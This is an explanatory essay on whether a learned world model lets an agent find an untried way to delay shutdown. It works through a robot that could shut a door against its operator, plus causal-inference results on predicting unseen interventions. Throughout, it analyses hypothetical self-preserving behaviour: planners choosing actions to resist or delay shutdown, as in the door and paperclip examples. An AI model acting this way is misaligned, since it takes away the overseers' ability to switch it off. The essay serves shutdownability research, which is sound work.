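# Can a learned world model represent a way to delay shutdown that was never used in training?

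## The question, and the training it supposes

In reinforcement learning, a training algorithm scores the results of an agent's actions with a numerical reward and adjusts the agent towards actions that scored well. Some of these agents also learn a world model, which predicts what will follow from an action in a given situation, and choose actions by comparing its predictions. AI safety researchers want such agents to accept shutdown. One conceivable approach is to train the agent in environments where nothing it does changes when shutdown happens, so that it is never rewarded for delaying shutdown. The world model may still predict, correctly or not, that an action the agent has never used would keep it running longer. The agent could then choose that action even though training never rewarded it.

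### Terms

"World model" has no settled meaning. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) notes that the term is used for predictive dynamics models, generative video models and learned simulators, among others, and defines it broadly as a learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decision-making. Zhu also distinguishes passive models, which learn regularities from observation, from action-conditioned models, which predict how the environment responds to an action. The shutdown question requires an action-conditioned model, because the agent has to compare actions such as shutting a door and leaving it open. The model must also predict whether the episode ends, and some designs have a separate output for this, called the termination head.

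The planner is the part of an agent that compares candidate actions by their predicted consequences and picks one. Not every agent has a planner. Zhu defines a policy as a mapping from the history of interaction to a distribution over actions, and an agent can learn one without an explicit model of the world.

Termination is the end of an episode or run, by shutdown or otherwise. The documentation for imitation, a software library for learning from demonstrations, contrasts episodes that end after a fixed number of steps with episodes that end when some condition holds. In CartPole, a standard exercise, the episode ends when the pole falls, so an agent that balances well gets longer episodes. If the number of steps were fixed, skill would not affect the episode's length.

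A shutdown lever is any action, or sequence of actions, that would change when shutdown happens. The most relevant levers here are those that would delay it. For example, in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) trained simple agents in small grid worlds. In one of these, an episode ends after four steps by default, but an agent that enters a particular cell presses a "shutdown-delay button" that adds four more. In a grid world from *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), the agent can push buttons that disable shutdown.

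Training has uninfluenceable termination when no action the agent took changed the probability or the time of termination. An action that would have changed either may still have been available throughout training, as long as the agent never took it.

### The robot and the door

A robot earns 1 for every step it works. At the end of each step, an operator switches it off with probability 0.1. This is the hazard, the probability that termination happens at the next step, given that it has not happened yet. Because the hazard is constant, the expected run is 1/0.1 = 10 steps and the expected earnings are 10.

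The robot's room has a door. Shutting it takes no time and subtracts 1 from the robot's total reward. If the door works, it stops four visits in five, so the hazard falls to 0.02 and the expected run rises to 1/0.02 = 50 steps. The robot's expected total reward is then 50 − 1 = 49. If the door does not work, the hazard stays at 0.1 and the expected total is 10 − 1 = 9.

### Where the question arises

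Elliott Thornley, a researcher at MIT, proposes in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) that agents be trained to have "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", or POST. A trajectory is one possible course of the agent's life, and its length is the time until shutdown. A POST agent prefers some ten-step trajectories to other ten-step trajectories but has no preference between a ten-step trajectory and a fifty-step one. Thornley argues that, under some further conditions, such an agent will not sacrifice anything to shift the odds between lengths, and so will not sacrifice anything to resist shutdown.

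Thornley's own training regime includes many levers, or ways for the agent to influence when shutdown occurs. His earlier post *The Shutdown Problem*, since superseded, places the agent in environments with such levers early in reinforcement learning, and gives it less reward for repeatedly choosing the same trajectory length. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to larger agents and to language models. Under uninfluenceable termination, the developer instead leaves the agent no levers that work, which on its face takes less effort than training it to be neutral about them.

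The updated version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* shows the appeal of training without a working delay button. Its comparison agents trained with a working button and an ordinary reward for collecting coins. They scored 0.000 on a measure of how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the available trajectory lengths, because they settled on one length in each grid. Ordinary reward and a working button together produced a preference about length, which suggests that removing the button might prevent one.

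A second attraction of training without effective levers is that it might make the agent certain that it cannot affect the probability of shutdown, since this would be true in training. Cullen and colleagues write that agents with the kind of neutrality Thornley wants act like expected utility maximisers who have that certainty. But the agent could lose it. Thornley and colleagues object to a related idea, making the agent believe that shutdown is impossible, because the agent might come to recognise that the belief is false.

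### The no-gradient argument

The case for expecting no preference about length runs as follows.

1. Reward changes behaviour through differences in return. The algorithm makes an action more likely when runs that contain it earned more than runs that do not.
2. Under uninfluenceable termination, nothing the agent did altered its chance of reaching any given step.
3. So no action ever earned more by making the run longer.
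4. So reward never reinforced an action for prolonging a run.
5. So the agent leaves training with no preference about how long it runs.

A little algebra shows where the name comes from. Let S(t) be the probability that a run reaches step t, and R(t) the average reward at step t among the runs that reach it. The expected return is

J = Σ S(t) R(t),

with the sum over all steps. For the robot with its door open, R(t) is always 1 and S(t) is 0.9 to the power t − 1, and the sum comes to 10. A small change in the agent's behaviour changes the return by roughly

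ΔJ ≈ Σ S(t) ΔR(t) + Σ R(t) ΔS(t).

The sum with ΔR(t) is what the agent gains by doing better at each step, and the sum with ΔS(t) is what it gains by reaching more steps. If nothing the agent can do affects termination, every ΔS(t) is zero, and the training gradient contains no push towards longer runs. If there is a working door that the robot never touched, the true ΔS(t) for shutting it is not zero, but the algorithm estimates the gradient from runs that happened, and none of them contains a shut door.

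Steps 1 to 4 are sound, but step 5 needs the extra assumption that an action can come to look worthwhile to the agent only through past reward. That is false for an agent with a planner, which calculates an action's value at the moment of choice from the model's forecast of what the action would do. If the robot's model predicts a hazard of 0.02 behind a shut door, the planner compares 49 for shutting the door with 10 for leaving it open, and shuts it. If the model predicts a hazard of 0.1 whether the door is open or shut, the planner compares 9 with 10 and leaves the door open. The reward, the planner and the robot's behavior in training are the same in both cases, and only the forecast for an action it had never taken differs. Even if the door is useless, a robot whose model wrongly predicts that shutting it will help will give up 1 unit of reward to try to keep the operator out.

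The gap is wider than it may look, for two reasons. First, the world model learns from prediction errors rather than reward. It must predict every termination in the data, so it keeps learning about shutdown even where reward gives no training signal about it. Second, a planner that adds up predicted reward until the predicted end of the run assigns value to longer runs simply by adding. Where the agent could not influence termination, training neither rewarded nor penalised this summing for its effect on run length. Thornley's reward function, by contrast, does discourage consistently choosing the same length.

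Thornley and colleagues come close to stating this gap when they discuss another proposal, safe interruptibility, which combines a special interruption policy with a learning algorithm suited to it. They write that the method only ensures that the agent is never rewarded for avoiding shutdown, and that the agent "might still misgeneralize to resisting shutdown in deployment". They do not say how, but one specific way it could happen is that a planner's world model forecasts that an action would delay shutdown, even though the agent never used that action to do so in training.

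*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) shows that training doesn't settle an agent's goals either, since many reward functions are equally compatible with what the agent did. Under simplifying assumptions, the agent avoids shutdown in a new state for a share n/(n+1) of these functions. Here n is the number of ways the proof can swap the reward of the shutdown state with the reward of a state the agent can keep returning to. But the theorem concerns optimal policies, which already reflect which actions lead to shutdown. It doesn't explain how an agent would learn this if none of its actions had ever affected whether it was shut down.

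### Three claims that are easy to confuse

A model may represent shutdown without representing that some action delays it, and even if it represents both, the planner may not use that information.

A model represents shutdown if it predicts, for example, a 0.1 probability of shutdown at every step. It can learn this from the fraction of steps that ended a run, without considering actions. To represent that shutting the door delays shutdown, it must predict a lower probability with the door shut, such as 0.02, than with it open. The planner may still not use this difference. It must have shutting the door among its candidate actions, and it must look far enough ahead for the benefit of the extra steps to outweigh the loss from shutting the door. A planner that looks only one step ahead counts the loss but none of the benefit.

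Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others. Thornley argues that a competent agent will give some positive probability to the same trajectory lengths whatever it does, because an agent that updates on evidence in the standard way can never revise a probability of zero. That argument is about representing shutdown. A robot whose model gives shutdown a probability of 0.1 whether the door is open or shut satisfies the requirement, but its model doesn't represent that the door could delay shutdown.

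Thornley's worked example is close to the robot's situation. An agent that cares only about paperclips can allow shutdown or resist it. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip now and has a 0.1 chance of a further step, in which it would make two more. If it resists, it gives up the first paperclip but raises the chance of the further step to 0.9. Allowing shutdown yields 1.2 paperclips on average and resisting yields 1.8, so an agent that maximises the expected total resists. The example can reasonably stipulate the 0.1 and the 0.9 because it is meant to show what different preferences imply. An agent that has never had an effective lever would have to get those two numbers from its model.

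Behavioural tests have the opposite limitation. Shutdown evaluations of language models, such as *ShutdownMod* (2026), measure only what the agent does. An agent that complies may have failed to predict the lever's effect, or predicted it and not acted.

### Four kinds of training

"Never used in training" covers several situations, each with different data for the model. In all of them, the robot's own runs averaged ten steps.

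- Absent lever: the training room had no door. The robot meets one for the first time in deployment. Its data contain nothing about doors and operators, and any forecast has to come from what the model learned about other things, such as walls that block the robot's own path.
- Untried lever: the room had a door, and it stood open in every run. The robot could have shut it and never did. The data fit a door that stops four visits in five exactly as well as they fit a door that stops none.
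- Disconnected lever: the robot shut the door many times, but the operator had another way in and the hazard stayed at 0.1. The model learns, correctly, that shutting the door costs 1 and changes nothing. If the other entrance is gone in deployment, the forecast is wrong, with a great deal of data behind it.
- Observed lever: the robot never shut its own door, but its training data include other robots that shut theirs, or written accounts of people doing so, and the operator came less often. The model has evidence that shut doors go with long runs. It has none about this robot's hand on this door, and must carry the lesson across.

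The no-gradient argument applies equally to these four cases, since no action by the robot ever lengthened a run in any of them. But the cases affect the model's forecast very differently. Training doesn't settle the forecast if the door was untried, pushes it towards "no effect" if the door was disconnected, and pushes it towards an effect if the door was observed.

Real training rarely falls wholly under one heading, and in much of it the agent can influence when an episode ends. This is true of CartPole and of any task that a language model can finish by emitting a stop token, which *Towards Shutdownable Agents* lists among the ways an agent can affect the length of its trajectory. A termination head trained only on whether the episode is over does not distinguish finishing a task from being shut down, though a developer might. Thornley makes a similar distinction in *The Shutdown Problem*,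 where trajectory length counts only the time until someone presses the shutdown button, so an agent disabled by a passing car has not thereby had a shorter trajectory.

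## Why the training data alone cannot say what an untried lever does

The untried door is the easiest of the four cases to analyze exactly, because we can write down two models of the robot's world that differ only in what happens behind a shut door.

### Two models that fit the same records

In both models, the operator decides with probability 0.1 at the end of each step to switch the robot off. In M0, the operator has a remote switch, so the hazard is 0.1 whether the door is open or shut. In M1, the operator has to walk in and press a button on the robot, so the hazard is 0.1 with the door open and 0.02 with it shut.

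Suppose training consists of 1,000 runs, all with the door open, that add up to 10,000 steps. Then 1,000 steps ended a run and 9,000 did not. The likelihood of these records, meaning the probability that a model assigns to them, is

0.1¹⁰⁰⁰ × 0.9⁹⁰⁰⁰

under M0. It is the same under M1, because the two models give the same hazard at every step with the door open. By Bayes' rule, the odds between M0 and M1 after training are the odds before training times the ratio of the two likelihoods. That ratio is exactly 1, so the odds stay where they were, and a million more runs of the same sort would leave them there.

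Many other models fit the records equally well. In one, a shut door alarms the operator and raises the hazard to 0.5, so the records don't show whether shutting the door would delay shutdown or hasten it. Testing on runs held out of training doesn't help either, because the same robot produced those runs with the door open, and M0 and M1 score the same on them.

Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*. They consider systems of two-valued variables in which each variable follows an unknown rule, and they assume the learner already knows which variables affect which. Each combination of inputs that never occurred leaves one entry of a rule undetermined. With m undetermined entries and no noise in the rules, 2ᵐ complete sets of rules fit the data perfectly and have the same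 likelihood. More data eventually determine the entries for rare combinations, but not for those that the data-collecting process produces with probability zero. For example, a robot will eventually learn what shutting the door does if it shuts the door once in 500 runs, but not if its policy never shuts it.

They also prove that any learner's worst-case error rate on interventions is at least half the largest disagreement between two sets of rules that fit the data. This lower bound can fall as rare combinations turn up and fewer sets of rules fit, but it never reaches zero if some intervention's result depends on combinations that the data-collecting process cannot produce. In their experiment, ordinary image networks learned from 60,000 pictures of coloured digits in which ink hue varied with digit size. The networks made no errors on held-out pictures, but when the researchers edited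 a single digit, the networks' answers differed from labels based on the digits' shapes for 26% of the edits.

Yu (2026) makes the same argument for agents that learn from demonstrations in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, and calculates how much reward they can lose by not knowing what an untried action does. In his example, the demonstrator always takes an action that gives a reward of 1/2. The other action gives 1 in one world and 0 in another. A learner that has only the demonstrations must behave the same way in both worlds, so in at least one of them its reward is at least 1/4 below the best possible. Trying the other action once removes this shortfall.

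The robot's possible losses are more lopsided. If the door works (M1), leaving it open forgoes 49 − 10 = 39, and if it doesn't (M0), shutting it loses 1. A robot that shuts the door with probability p therefore loses 39(1 − p) in M1 and p in M0, and it minimises the larger of these losses by setting p = 39/40. If the robot instead averages over the two models, giving M1 probability q, shutting the door has an expected reward of 9 + 40q, which exceeds the 10 from leaving it open when q is above 1/40. So not knowing whether the door works gives a reward-maximising robot no reason to leave it open.

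The developer could test whether M1 is true by having the robot shut the door in some training runs. But if M1 is true, shutting the door makes those runs last longer, so the robot can now influence termination in training.

### Coverage, and observing as opposed to acting

The training data lack coverage of the untried door. Coverage means that the data contain each relevant action in each relevant situation, a condition called positivity or overlap in causal inference. Yu writes it as p(a | h) > 0, where p(a | h) is the probability that the recorded behaviour takes action a after history h, and requires it for every pair of history and action to be evaluated. Data on the same action in other situations are not enough. If a robot shut the door many times, but only at night when the building was empty, it still has no data on shutting the door while an operator is nearby.

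Even full coverage may not be enough, because observing a shut door differs from shutting one. The share of steps that ended a run while the door was shut estimates P(end | door shut). A planner needs P(end | do(door shut)), where "do" is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for an intervention: the agent sets the door itself, regardless of whatever would normally have led to its being shut. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, a review of the field, note that conclusions about interventions need assumptions beyond those for conclusions about associations. Yu lists three conditions under which the two probabilities agree:

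- Consistency: when the record shows action a, the recorded outcome is the one that a produces.
- Positivity: the coverage condition above.
- Conditional exchangeability: once one knows the recorded history, the choice of action carries no further information about what each action would have led to.

Exchangeability usually holds for a robot that learns from its own runs. Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026) prove in *WhatIf* that the recorded transition probabilities equal the interventional ones for every action with coverage, provided that the recorded history contains everything the policy used to choose. Part of the physical state may be hidden. For example, a robot that cannot see where the operator is can still learn correctly what shutting the door does, as long as its choice to shut it didn't depend on the operator's location in some unrecorded way. But Yang and colleagues add that a deterministic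 policy supplies no evidence about the actions it doesn't take, so a robot that has never shut the door lacks coverage for that action.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves a more general theorem that writers on this subject often appeal to. It describes a system by a structural causal model, which consists of hidden background variables with a probability distribution and, for each observed variable, a function that computes it from background variables and other observed variables. Intervening on a variable means replacing its function with a constant. M0 and M1 are small models of this type, with the operator's decision and the strength of the door as background variables.

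Such a model can be used to answer questions at three layers, which the chapter associates with seeing, doing and imagining. The first layer covers the probabilities of what one observes, the second what would happen under an intervention, and the third what would have happened in a past case had someone acted differently. For a given model, a higher layer "collapses" to a lower one if every other model with the same answers at the lower layer also has the same answers at the higher one.

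According to the theorem, the layers collapse only for a set of models with measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has probability zero of being in that set. The observational and interventional layers never collapse, because for every structural causal model there is another with the same observational probabilities but a different answer about some intervention.

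One of their examples has complete coverage. Half of the patients take a treatment, half recover, and a quarter fall into each of the four combinations. In one model, the treatment does nothing, so half would recover if everyone had to take it. In the other, the hidden factors that decide who takes the treatment also affect recovery, and three quarters would recover if everyone had to take it. Both models produce the same observed proportions, so no number of observations can distinguish them.

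The theorem is narrower than its usual summary, that one cannot get causes from correlations. It assumes finitely many variables with finitely many values, and no causal loops. The robot's run fits these assumptions if one caps its length and treats each step as a new set of variables. Under the theorem, at least one question about interventions goes unanswered, but a particular question may still have an answer. The theorem also applies to a learner who assumes almost nothing about the mechanisms. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a general impossibility result, since much of the work in their field is on assumptions, such as a known causal graph, that allow inferences from observation to intervention.

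Data cannot always confirm such assumptions. Jakobsen (2021), in *Causality and Generalizability*, writes that inferring causal effects from observational data requires some unfalsifiable causal assumptions. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, prove that no statistical test can verify an assumption strong enough to license inferences from experiments to counterfactuals in general, and their result also covers infinitely many variables. The missing information can also be large. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs systems in which a description of constant length is enough to answer the observational questions, but answering the interventional questions takes a description whose length in bits grows with the square of the system's size.

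The theorem compares a learner who only watches with one who knows the result of every intervention. The robot falls between the two, because it acts, and Bareinboim and colleagues place reinforcement learning on the layer of doing. It has interventional data about working with the door open but none about shutting it. The pair M0 and M1 shows directly that such data isn't enough to determine what shutting the door does, so the case of the untried door should rest on that pair rather than on the theorem. The theorem matters more for data that the robot did not generate, such as videos, logs and text, which may contain many shut doors and still leave their effect undetermined.

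### A lever that the robot used without effect

In the disconnected case the robot did shut the door, and the records favour one model over the other. Consider a run of T steps with the door shut from the start. M0 gives it probability 0.9^(T−1) × 0.1 and M1 gives it 0.98^(T−1) × 0.02. The ratio in favour of M0 is

5 × (0.9/0.98)^(T−1).

A run that ends at the first step favours M0 by a factor of 5, and each step the robot survives multiplies the ratio by about 0.918. If the true hazard is 0.1, the robot survives nine steps per run on average. The average logarithm of the ratio is then ln 5 + 9 ln(0.9/0.98) ≈ 0.84, so the geometric mean of the ratio is about 2.3 per run. Ten runs typically give about 4,600 to 1 in favour of M0. A single run can mislead, since about one in seven lasts 20 steps or more and favours M1.

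Ten runs are enough only because the door in M1 is so effective. Suppose the rival model gives a hazard of 0.05 behind the shut door. Shutting the door would still be worthwhile (20 − 1 = 19 against 10), but ten runs favour M0 over this rival by only about 8 to 1. Shutting the door is worthwhile at any hazard below 1/11, and reaching odds of 4,600 to 1 against a hazard of 1/11 takes about 1,700 runs. If weak levers matter, a developer who disconnects levers so that the model will learn they are useless therefore needs the agent to use each one very often.

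The forecast the model learns from these runs is right in training but wrong in a deployment where the operator has no other entrance. There, the robot will leave the door open even though shutting it would delay shutdown. This mistake benefits the developer, but it may not last. If the robot keeps learning in deployment, each run with the door shut will favour M1 by a geometric mean of about 13, and four such runs would typically outweigh ten from training. A robot that believes the door is useless for delaying shutdown won't shut it for that purpose, but it might shut it for another reason, such as to keep out a draught.

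How firmly the training evidence carries over also depends on the model's inputs. In the training records, the door is shut only in a room with another entrance. If the model takes that entrance into account, a shut door in a room without one is a new combination at deployment, and the training data determine the forecast no better than they did for the untried door. The model will be confidently wrong only if it ignores the other entrance.

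### A room without a door

M0 and M1 both contain a variable for the door, but a model trained in rooms without doors may not. Many world models compress camera images into a smaller internal state and predict from that state. Training in doorless rooms does not require the compression to preserve the difference between a door and a wall, or between an open door and a shut one. If the difference is lost, the model must predict the same hazard for both. Its output on the robot's question then matches M0's, even though the model contains nothing about doors. If some of the difference survives, the model will make a forecast from an input unlike any it was trained on.

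This makes it harder to find out what a model has learned. Khanzadeh and colleagues propose a procedure that starts with a set of candidate models and runs interventions for which the candidates predict different results. It discards the candidates that the results contradict and stops when no permitted intervention can separate the rest. If the truth was among the candidates, those that remain match it on every permitted intervention. On the digit pictures, this took an average of 13.6 edits per picture. But if the truth was not a candidate, the procedure can certify a wrong model without any sign of error. In one test, a network bypassed an internal unit on which every candidate relied, and twenty extra random interventions refuted 69% of the certificates that covered interventions on that unit. Testing whether a model from doorless rooms is closer to M0 or to M1 carries the same risk,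 because both candidates assume a door.

### When someone else chose the recorded actions

An agent may also learn from records of actions chosen by a person or another system. Confounding arises when whoever chose the actions knew something that affects the outcome but is missing from the model's data.

Suppose a supervisor steers the robot and knows the operator's rota, which is not in the records. On quiet days the hazard is 0.02 and the supervisor shuts the door. On busy days the hazard is 0.1 and the supervisor leaves it open. The door has no effect on the hazard. In the records, though, the hazard is 0.02 with the door shut and 0.1 with it open, which is exactly what M1 predicts. No recorded action changed when any run ended, so the no-gradient argument applies in full, yet the model still wrongly learns that shutting the door delays shutdown. The robot will then give up 1 to shut the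 door on a busy day, even though this won't delay shutdown.

The bias can also hide a lever that works. Suppose the supervisor shuts the door only on days when the operator is unusually determined and the hazard with an open door would be 0.5. The shut door stops four visits in five, which lowers the hazard to 0.1. On ordinary days the door stays open and the hazard is also 0.1, so in the records the door appears to have no effect.

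Yu's second construction has this form. A hidden coin decides the demonstrator's action, and the outcome copies the action in one world and the coin in the other. Both worlds produce identical records, in which every action appears, but the effect of acting differs between them. Bareinboim and colleagues use an invented drug to show how large such an error can be. Among patients who took it, 74% survived, against 32% of those who did not. If everyone took it, 25% would survive, and if nobody did, 40% would. Doctors had given the drug mainly to patients with a symptom that only people with natural resistance to the disease develop, and the drug harms everyone else. A model trained only on records of drug use and survival could not correct for this, though it could if the records included the symptom.

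In *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023) call a world "compatible" if it reproduces the recorded trajectories exactly. They measure how much the value of a new policy varies across compatible worlds. This variation persists with unlimited data and even when the environment has no randomness. They treat incomplete coverage as a separate source of error, which is also independent of the amount of data.

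Confounding is mainly a danger for the observed lever, where the evidence comes from other robots or people. According to Yang and colleagues' result, an agent that trains only on its own actions largely avoids it. This may not hold if the policy receives information that the world model doesn't, such as a camera feed of the corridor. Even when nothing is hidden from it, a learner can rely on something that merely accompanies shutdown, an error known as causal confusion.

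### Where the forecast for an untried lever comes from

A trained network returns a number for any input, including a shut door that never appeared in its training data. The learner's assumptions, including ones nobody chose deliberately, determine that number when the data don't. The model therefore has a forecast for the lever even when the lever's effect is not identifiable from the data, and that forecast isn't necessarily "no effect".

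A very small model can show this. It computes the hazard as 1/(1 + e^−(b + wx)), where x is a code for the door's position, and gradient descent adjusts b and w, which both start at zero. The training data are the 1,000 runs with the door open. Only the numbers that code for "open" and "shut" vary.

| Code for open | Code for shut | Predicted hazard, open | Predicted hazard, shut | Predicted total if the robot shuts the door |
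|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 9 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.036 | 27 |

If "open" is coded as 0, w never affects a prediction in training and stays at zero, so the model predicts that shutting the door has no effect. If "open" is coded as 1, the training data determine only the sum of b and w. Training adjusts both by the same amount, so each ends up at −ln 3. The forecast is then 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25 for a shut door coded as 0, and 1/(1 + 27) ≈ 0.036 for a shut door coded as 2.

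All three versions fit the training records equally well. Each values leaving the door open at 10, but the third values shutting it more highly, so a planner that uses the third will shut the door. A large model has more to draw on than an arbitrary code, such as what it has learned about other barriers and visitors. That knowledge makes its forecast accurate only if this door and this operator resemble those, and the records of an open door contain no evidence of whether they do.

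## Assumptions under which an untried action can be predicted

Records of an open door don't determine what a shut one does, but they may if the learner adds assumptions. Statisticians have several results in which, under such assumptions, data on some interventions determine the effect of one that nobody performed. *Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) fits many of these results into one framework and shows why the assumptions are needed. In its main example, an unknown function converts each condition, such as an action or an environment, into a setting that shapes the data. If that function is unrestricted, the data don't determine its value at an unseen condition, so a prediction needs an assumption that relates that condition to the seen ones. For nonlinear models, *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) also concludes that strong assumptions are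 necessary once the inputs leave the range covered in training.

### A dial turned further than before

Suppose the robot's door has a spring, and a dial sets how stiff the spring is. In training the robot tried settings from 0 to 1. How long would the operator take to get in at a setting of 3? Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, give conditions under which data from the lower settings answer such a question. Their model has one equation for each variable after the action A:

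Z = M₀A + V

X = g₀(Z)

Y = ℓ(Z) + U

A is the dial setting, and Z is a hidden state, here how hard the door is to push. M₀ is an unknown number (a matrix if there are several dials), and V stands for everything else that affects the state, such as draughts and damp. X is the robot's sensor readings. Y is the outcome, here the operator's time to get in, and U stands for the other influences on Y, which average zero. In training, A varies independently of V and U. V and U may depend on each other, so the model allows hidden confounding between the state and the outcome.

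Under these equations, the average outcome of setting the dial to a new value a* is

E[Y | do(A = a*)] = E[ℓ(M₀a* + V)].

Fitting a curve of Y against A isn't enough to find it, because two models of this form can make the same predictions at every setting used in training and different predictions beyond those settings. The variation in V supplies the missing information. Say M₀ is 2. With the dial at 3, the door's resistance is 6 plus V. With the dial at 1, it is 2 plus V, which comes to 6 on a day when draughts add 4. The training data therefore include the operator's response to a resistance of 6. This reasoning assumes that V adds to the dial's effect without altering it, and that V has full support, meaning it has some chance of falling near any value.

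Since the robot sees X and not Z, it must also recover the state from its sensors. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that it can do so up to an affine transformation, which stretches, mixes and shifts the coordinates of Z. The main further conditions are:

- g₀ is smooth and loses no information about Z.
- The dials can push the state in every direction, so there are at least as many dials as dimensions of Z.
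- The settings tried in training include an open set. For a single dial, this means an unbroken interval and not just isolated points.

An affine copy of Z is enough, because the learner can fit the outcome in the new coordinates. Under some regularity conditions, the average outcome is then identifiable at every dial setting. In practice, the method trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses X and reconstructs it, and penalises it if the average code isn't linear in A. The residual from a linear regression of the code on A is an estimate of V.

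The tests were all simulations. In one, with 10,000 observations, an ordinary network that predicted Y from A failed outside the training range. The new method extrapolated almost perfectly when the training range was widest, and less well when it was narrower. The theory assumes unlimited data, and full support can be of little help when data are limited. If V has a standard normal distribution, a value of 4 or more occurs about 3 times in 100,000, so 10,000 observations would probably include none.

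If termination was uninfluenceable in training, the dial never affected when the operator got in and ended the run, so the average of Y was the same at every setting the robot tried. When V is Gaussian and ℓ is bounded, that average is an analytic function of the setting, and an analytic function that is flat over an interval is flat everywhere. The method can therefore make a forecast for the disconnected lever, if that lever is a dial, but it would forecast that no setting delays the operator, even beyond the range tried. A door that latches when the dial passes 2 would break the assumptions, because no draught can work the latch.

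### A switch never touched

If an ordinary door stood open in every run, A is always 0. Then Z = V whatever M₀ is, so the data fit every value of M₀ equally well. The open-set condition also fails, because A takes only one value and a single point contains no interval.

This formulation separates two things the robot may not know: how its push affects the door, and how a shut door affects the operator. If the wind blew the door shut in some runs, the model could learn from them how a shut door affects visits. It would still have to learn from other data that the robot's own push shuts the door.

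von Kügelgen, Ketterer and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption*, reach a similar limit from work on gene knockouts. In their model, each perturbation moves a hidden state by a fixed amount, and the movements add up. Under their assumptions, which include an invertible map from state to measurements and sufficiently varied training data, an unseen perturbation is predictable if its label is a linear combination of labels in the data, all measured relative to a reference condition. A biologist who has knocked out two genes separately can then predict the double knockout. But if each perturbation has its own on/off label, no combination of the others produces the label of one that nobody has tried. They add that if a perturbation is present in every dataset, its effect can't be separated from the base state. The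 robot's open door is in exactly that position.

Descriptions of actions can get around the limit. In an example from von Kügelgen and colleagues, two tried perturbations have the descriptions (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, −1, 1), and an untried one has (1.2, 0.8, 0.8, 1.2). The untried description equals the first plus 0.2 times the second, so its effect on the hidden state is the first effect plus 0.2 times the second. Such descriptions might come from published literature, other data or a pretrained model. Similarly, a robot could describe its own door as being like a gate it has watched someone shut. This approach covers the observed lever, and it could cover an untried or absent one if the model had data on similar objects. It assumes that similar descriptions correspond to similar effects.

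A correct prediction of the hidden state may still lead to a wrong forecast. In one simulation by von Kügelgen and colleagues, the predicted state was correct but lay mostly outside the region seen in training, and the network that converted it back into measurements got them partly wrong. On real gene data, their method did better than earlier deep networks but only about as well as its own linear version.

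### Levers used separately and then together

Suppose a robot's room has two doors, and the operator uses whichever is open. In training, the robot shut each door many times but never both at once, and the chance of shutdown stayed at 0.1 per step. No action it took in training affected shutdown, but shutting both doors would delay it. The operator would then try both doors, and each would stop four attempts in five. The chance of getting in would be 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so the chance of shutdown would fall to 0.036 per step and the expected run would be about 27.8 steps. After subtracting 1 for each door shut, the robot's expected return would be about 25.8, compared with 10 with the doors open.

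The single-door records can't establish this, because they fit an operator with a remote switch just as well. *Learning Joint Nonlinear Effects from Single-variable Interventions* (Saengkyongam and Silva, 2020) proves that single-variable interventions don't generally determine joint effects, using two models that are each driven by one hidden coin. The models agree on all observations and on every intervention on one variable. But setting one variable to 0 and the other to 1 produces the outcome with probability p in one model and never in the other, where p is the coin's chance of heads. The paper also proves that joint effects become identifiable if the causal structure is known and acyclic and each variable has additive Gaussian noise.

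*Learning Joint Interventional Effects from Single-Variable Interventions in Additive Models* (Kekić, Garrido Mejia and Schölkopf, 2025) allows any noise distribution but requires the outcome to be a sum of separate terms, one for each action and its hidden confounder. It also requires the training data to cover the same combinations of actions as the joint intervention, so its result doesn't apply to the room with two doors. Shutting either door alone has no effect there, so a learner that assumed additivity anyway would wrongly predict that shutting both has no effect. *Estimating Joint Interventional Distributions from Marginal Interventional Data* (2024) has a result for two binary causes that similarly requires every combination of the causes to have positive probability, and the argument doesn't extend directly to more causes.

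Additivity suits hazards badly because it can give a negative hazard, which is impossible. Suppose shutting a working door lowers the hazard from 0.1 to 0.02. In a building where the operator visits half as often, the hazard starts at 0.05, and subtracting the same 0.08 gives −0.03. Multiplying by 0.2 instead, the same proportional reduction as in the first building, gives 0.01, which is a possible value.

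Bravo-Hermsdorff, Watson and colleagues (2023), in *Intervention Generalization*, build their account on products. They assume that the probability of the data x, with the switches set to σ, is proportional to a product of factors, each of which depends on only some of the switches. With three switches it might be

p(x; σ₁, σ₂, σ₃) ∝ f₁(x; σ₁, σ₂) × f₂(x; σ₂, σ₃).

If nobody has tried all three switches together, one can still calculate the result from three other experiments:

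p(x; 1, 1, 1) ∝ p(x; 1, 1, 0) × p(x; 0, 1, 1) / p(x; 0, 1, 0).

Writing each term as a product of factors shows why, since everything cancels except f₁(x; 1, 1) and f₂(x; 1, 1). In this example, six of the eight combinations are enough to determine the other two. The method works even with hidden variables and feedback, and it doesn't assume smoothness. It requires that the learner know which switches share a factor, that every outcome possible in one experiment be possible in all of them, and that the training data contain enough combinations. For factor structures like this one, the data are sufficient if they include every combination of the switches within each factor, with the other switches at their baseline.

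The effect of shutting one door depends on whether the other is shut, so the two doors share a factor and the formula needs data with both shut. The formula also cannot predict the effect of an untried lever, because none of the data include the factor for "shut". It can predict the effect of an observed lever if another robot shut its own door and the same factors describe both rooms.

### How the door's effect can follow from other mechanisms

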